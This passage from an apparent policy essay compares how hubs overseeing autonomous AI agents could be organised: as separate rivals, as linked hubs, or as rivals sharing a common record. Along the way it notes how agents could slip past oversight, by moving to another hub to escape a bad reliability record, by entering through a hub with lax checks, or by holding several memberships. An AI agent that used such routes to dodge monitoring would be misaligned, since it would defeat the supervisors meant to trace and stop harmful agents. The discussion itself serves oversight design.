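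The best argument for **unconnected rivals** is that one operator's failure or bad decision need not affect the others. Customers can choose between hubs, and an outbreak that starts at one hub may stay there. As long as most agents pay immediately, splitting their traffic between hubs also loses much less netting than splitting swaps between clearinghouses did.

However, an agent that loses access to one hub can move to another, and no hub can monitor everything it does. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan propose a clearinghouse that keeps a private record of each agent's reliability. If rival clearinghouses kept separate records, an agent with a bad history at one could start over with a clean record at another. The protection against outbreaks would also weaken as more agents joined several hubs.

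Linked hubs could let an agent's owner choose one hub and still deal with agents everywhere. That hub would see all the agent's dealings through the network and could cut it off from the other hubs at once. Customers would keep some choice, and no single operator would control all access.

Linking hubs also makes each one depend on the weakest checks in the network. An agent approved by a hub with lax checks could reach customers of a stricter one, and more connections could turn a small outbreak into a large one. Hubs could limit the damage by repeating the checks for dangerous requests, capping what imported approvals allow, or closing a link in an emergency, but each precaution would make the link less useful. Agents might also keep several memberships, as many European clearing members did, and their home hub would then no longer have a full record of their activity.

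The advantage of **rivals with a shared record** is that a supervisor could see activity across hubs without making them guarantee each other's payments or accept each other's approvals. Existing services could keep their own systems and send reports in a common format. An investigator could then use those reports to trace a chain of agents that no single hub's records would show in full.

But a record alone does not stop anything. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that reviewing events afterwards becomes an ineffective way to manage risk when AI systems act on their own. Anyone who could use the record to block an agent at every hub would hold much of the power that makes a single hub worrying. One false entry could also shut an innocent agent out of every hub.
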